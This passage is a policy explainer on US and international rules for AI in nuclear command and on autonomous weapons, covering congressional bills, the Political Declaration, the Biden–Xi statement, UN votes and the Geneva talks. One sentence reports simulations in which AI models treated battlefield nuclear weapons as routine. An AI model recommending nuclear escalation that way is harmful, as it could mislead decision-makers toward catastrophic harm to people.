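Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft is firmer than section 1638, which doesn't forbid anything. But if it means only that AI may not make the decision, it would cover less than the 2022 pledge, because software could still supply the warning and the advice.

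A stand-alone bill of 2 June from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, goes further and would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The committee left that ban out of its draft. Depending on how the bill defines targeting, the ban could affect peacetime planning as well as choices in a crisis. Lin considers AI much safer for planning targets in advance, when people have time to check its suggestions, than for selecting them in real time. A ban on both would prevent some low-risk uses, but Congress would not have to define where planning ends and a crisis begins.

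A third proposal, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to "execute" a nuclear launch or detonation, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. That wording is aimed at the last steps of the process rather than the decision, which is the focus of the committee's wording.

None of these bans was law at the start of December. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, still described the Senate's defence bill as the committee's version. Until congressional leaders release the final text, it is unclear whether the bill still includes the nuclear clause.

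### In the loop in name only

Critics of the pledge mostly accept that a person will give the order, but they worry about what that person will know. Lin describes a fully automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision, and so is technically in the loop, but has only the information the machine provides. Automation bias makes this worse, since people often defer to computers even when they could object.

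Lin's example would satisfy the 2021 commission's formula and probably the Senate clause. It is harder to reconcile with the 2022 pledge, which requires a human in the critical steps that inform the President. The Pentagon could comply with the pledge by adding an officer to approve the machine's assessment, but this would hardly help the President if the officer could not check the assessment independently.

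A false alarm in November 1979 shows why an independent check matters. Someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US command computer, and the system reported an attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in a real attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have been fooled, because the only clues that the attack was not real lay outside that data. This is a thought experiment about one incident, and engineers could give a modern system other sources to consult. Still, a human in the loop must be able to find out whether the machine's inputs are wrong.

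Reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, suggest that human approval can become a formality in conventional war, but this evidence applies only partly to nuclear weapons. The Israeli operators were handling a long series of similar targets, whereas a President would be making a decision that no predecessor has faced since 1945. The President would have strong reason to question the advice, but might have only minutes to do so.

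Even a sceptical President can choose only among the options presented. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that leave out more creative ones. According to the news digest Improve the News, critics also cite simulations in which AI models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as routine. Those results are relevant to what a machine might recommend, but they do not show whether a President would follow the recommendation.

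AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but at present not for nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they report some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* sees more urgency, because integration has begun before governments have the safeguards to manage it. The group wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review of its systems. Both accounts could be true if AI is entering through supporting systems. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Lin notes, it is not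 publicly known how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command.

Others think AI could improve the President's judgment. In a missile attack, a President might have only a few minutes to choose a response. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that software could estimate the military effects and civilian harm of alternative strikes, allowing more careful choices than are possible today. The article concedes that human advisers might do better still if they had hours or days. The Pentagon's 2022 review expects "time for full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. The software would therefore help most in the rare case where the President has almost no time, when nobody could check its estimates.

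Lin argues that the risks of AI depend on a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, its plans and how it commands them. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on warning, before the attack arrives. A false warning, from AI or anything else, could then start a war. A country without such missiles would have less reason to act at once, and so more time to discover that a warning was false. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

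Lin also proposes criteria for telling safer uses of AI from riskier ones. A use is safer if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear right answer to compare it with. It is also safer if the wider system can work without the AI, and if operators have an independent way to limit the damage from a failure. Predictive maintenance meets most of these criteria, but attack assessment does badly on them because a mistake could be catastrophic, officers may have only minutes to review the output, and an adversary's intentions are a matter of judgment.

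Some uses of AI could even strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously vets people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or drug misuse. Lin suggests that AI could search the many records involved and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a secure site, for example by how they walk. These are good uses for keeping the wrong person away from a weapon, but they do not help a President decide whether a warning is true.

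The Pentagon is conducting a Nuclear Strategy Review that may soon change US nuclear posture. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, are leading it. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), new guidance would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Colby and Correll said in August that the conditions under which the United States would consider nuclear use would stay the same, but it is not known whether the new guidance will repeat the 2022 pledge. Limited strikes would give a President more options to compare during a regional war, often with more time than a missile attack would allow. The quality of human advice, which the pledge addresses least precisely, could then matter more than the speed of the warning.

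## What has the United States agreed with other states?

The United States has not joined any treaty written to govern military AI. Its agreements with other governments are political commitments that are not legally binding. The broadest, the 2023 Political Declaration, covers every military use of AI and had 58 endorsers a year later. The narrowest is a single sentence on human control of nuclear use, which President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to in November 2024. The Trump administration has repeated the nuclear commitment, but in 2025 it voted against UN resolutions on military AI, AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons.

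### The Political Declaration

The State Department released the first version of a political declaration on military AI on 16 February 2023, at a summit on the subject in The Hague, and published a revised version that November. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration.

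The November text contains ten measures, several of which resemble the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. States should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee "high-consequence" uses, including weapons;
- train the people who use or approve the systems, so that they know the limits and do not trust the output too readily;
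- give each system a well-defined use;
- test it for that use throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Under the other four, states should adopt principles for military AI, reduce unintended bias, take appropriate care, and make sure their defence staff can audit the technology.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) says only what states "should" do, although AGORA's summary describes it as requiring legal compliance and mandating oversight and testing. Each government decides for itself which officials are senior enough to provide oversight and how much testing is enough, and no outside body checks these decisions.

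The declaration is broader than the directive because it applies to all military AI, not just weapons. A program that only recommends targets falls outside the directive, but it seems to be a high-consequence use under the declaration, so senior officials should oversee it.

The number of states endorsing the declaration rose quickly at first. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 in late November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service counted 58 a year later. The list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that November included allies such as France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, along with Libya, Malawi and Singapore. Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan were not on it, and China did not endorse the declaration either. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were the only nuclear-armed states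 that had endorsed it by then.

The endorsing states first met in March 2024, near Washington. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries. It also describes plans for three working groups, on assurance (mainly testing and safety), accountability and oversight, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The State Department wanted endorsing states to share good practice, exchange experts and help one another build skills. This could help a small defence ministry with no AI policy, but it gave the groups no power to find that a member had broken its commitments.

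It is unclear whether the declaration is still active under President Trump. When the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in March 2026, it still gave the count from November 2024 and mentioned no later work.

### What the revised text left out

beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the February version, which asked states to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had adopted this wording in 2022. The November version omits the nuclear clause. It also asks personnel to take "appropriate care" but no longer mentions appropriate levels of human judgment, the central phrase of the Pentagon's directive.

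Neither version explains the changes. One likely reason for removing the nuclear commitment is that almost all the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons and so had nothing to promise. Some of them, including Austria and Ireland, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons and might not have wanted to endorse a text on how to decide to use them. The removal did not weaken the US commitment, which was already in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but it let states join the declaration without taking a position on nuclear weapons.

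### The Biden–Xi statement

China took longer to make a similar promise. Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That month a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. China did not do so then. It had long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States, and in July 2024 it suspended them in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan.

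The two presidents met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House (2024) summary, both agreed on keeping "human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for weighing the risks of military AI and developing it prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in a briefing published by the White House (2024) that the two countries had never made the statement on nuclear weapons before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the US summary otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

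China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Both governments have therefore put the promise on record, but in separate accounts of a conversation rather than in a document the presidents signed.

The statement covers much less than the 2022 US pledge. It applies to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the warnings and advice that come before a decision and the steps that carry it out. It does not define "human control" or include a means of verification, which would be hard to devise because neither country is likely to let the other inspect the systems that command its nuclear forces.

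Both sides also probably gave up nothing, since neither was known to be planning what the two presidents ruled out. The statement is valuable mostly because China made it at all, which allowed other governments to hold both countries to it. The UN General Assembly cited it a year later.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This covers more weapons than the Lima statement, but it is no more precise about what the humans must do and does not mention the quality of the information they receive.

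There is no sign that President Trump and President Xi have renewed or extended the statement. The Arms Control Association's list of nuclear pledges, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no such step. It also reports that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

More countries have adopted the principle of human control of nuclear use, each in its own words. Russia said in its report to the 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan also supports the principle. The Arms Control Association calls this a "broad but loose consensus".

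### The summits on military AI

The clause that the United States had cut from its declaration reappeared in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a second summit on military AI, held in South Korea. The blueprint describes human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions as "especially crucial". The United States endorsed it, as did the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, so at least one nuclear-armed state outside the Western alliance could accept the wider wording. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording in Lima, which suggests that China may have objected to the words "informing and executing", though it may equally have disliked the forum.

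The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. This time the United States did not sign the closing declaration, and neither did China. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three non-binding resolutions on these subjects. The United States voted against all three, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

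| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | More international discussion, including a three-day meeting in 2026 |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | Human control and oversight of those systems, and published national policies |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva group's draft, with a view to negotiations |

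In 2025 the United States joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing the UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It described the resolution as a step towards a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. It called itself the "gold standard" for military AI because its military was the first to have a policy on autonomy in weapons, and it welcomed talks with other nations "outside the UN".

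The resolution did not set up any such regime, but the United States objected that it might lead to one. That is a coherent reason to oppose even a mild text, but the United States also did not sign the declaration at the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN. It may have objected to that declaration's contents, so this does not prove that the administration is unwilling to make any agreement.

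The vote on nuclear command looks stranger, because the resolution asks for something close to what the United States already promises. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also quotes the Biden–Xi statement with approval.

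In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France said on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States that they could not support the text because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three states also repeated their commitment to human control, including over the actions that inform a decision. The Trump administration thus joined in restating the promise in October 2025, seven months before it did so in its own report.

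The US pledge covers only "critical" actions, while the resolution covers command systems as a whole and asks governments to explain how they apply the principle. A government that wants to keep its nuclear procedures secret has a reason to avoid giving that explanation, even though the resolution makes an exception for national security. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

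None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the UN debated it. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers outside the command systems.

The United States also changed sides on autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly did not list it among the states that opposed or abstained on the first UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023, but it voted against the 2025 text, probably because that text looked ahead to negotiations. In a statement that autumn, the United States called the Geneva expert group "the best forum" for work on these weapons. That preference does not fully explain the vote, because the resolution asked the same group to finish its work,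 according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames this rule for the lack of results and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it.

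Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an agreed text from the talks in early September 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November start negotiations on rules.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

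*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. It says Russia was mainly responsible for weakening the outcome. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The convention has fewer members than that, so the count must include countries outside it.

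Reactions in Geneva to the agreement to hold more talks were divided. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it a "significant achievement", though she concedes that it may fall short. Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for international law, calls it two more years of delay.

### Shared norms or a treaty

Defenders of the US approach argue that governments can agree on norms now, whereas a treaty would take years and might never include the countries that matter most. The record partly supports them. The Political Declaration gained 47 endorsements within nine months of its first draft, while the Geneva talks have produced no binding rules in twelve years. But one reason the declaration gained support quickly is that it requires little of states, and Russia and China have not endorsed it either.

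A second argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons is that nobody could verify compliance. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself may look identical, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Inspectors would have to read the code, and no military would show them its latest version. A country that obeyed the treaty could then end up fighting one that had cheated.

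Supporters of a treaty can point out that the convention already bans blinding lasers without inspections, and that the United States accepted the ban. Law can influence what armies buy and train for even when nobody can inspect them. But armies had little need for blinding lasers. They would be far more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous drones, which could be decisive when an enemy is jamming communications.

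The United States also argues that autonomy could save civilian lives. A 2018 US paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, says automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". This is a stronger argument against a total ban than against the narrower rules that many governments now want. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control. Both prohibitions could still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

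Critics object that voluntary texts let a government appear restrained while keeping every option open. The United States could endorse its own declaration without giving up any weapons, because Pentagon policy already contained most of the measures. Defenders would answer that the declaration was meant to bring other armed forces up to a standard the United States had already set. If so, its success depends on what the other endorsers have changed, about which there is little public evidence.

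The votes of 2025 make the American case for norms over treaties harder to defend, because a government with that preference might be expected to support non-binding resolutions, as the United States had until then. The administration argues that UN texts tend to grow into binding rules. The resolution on autonomous weapons did look ahead to negotiations, but the one on military AI mostly called for further discussion.

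Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention without waiting for the United States or Russia, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. The consensus rule would not apply, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States never joined the mine ban.
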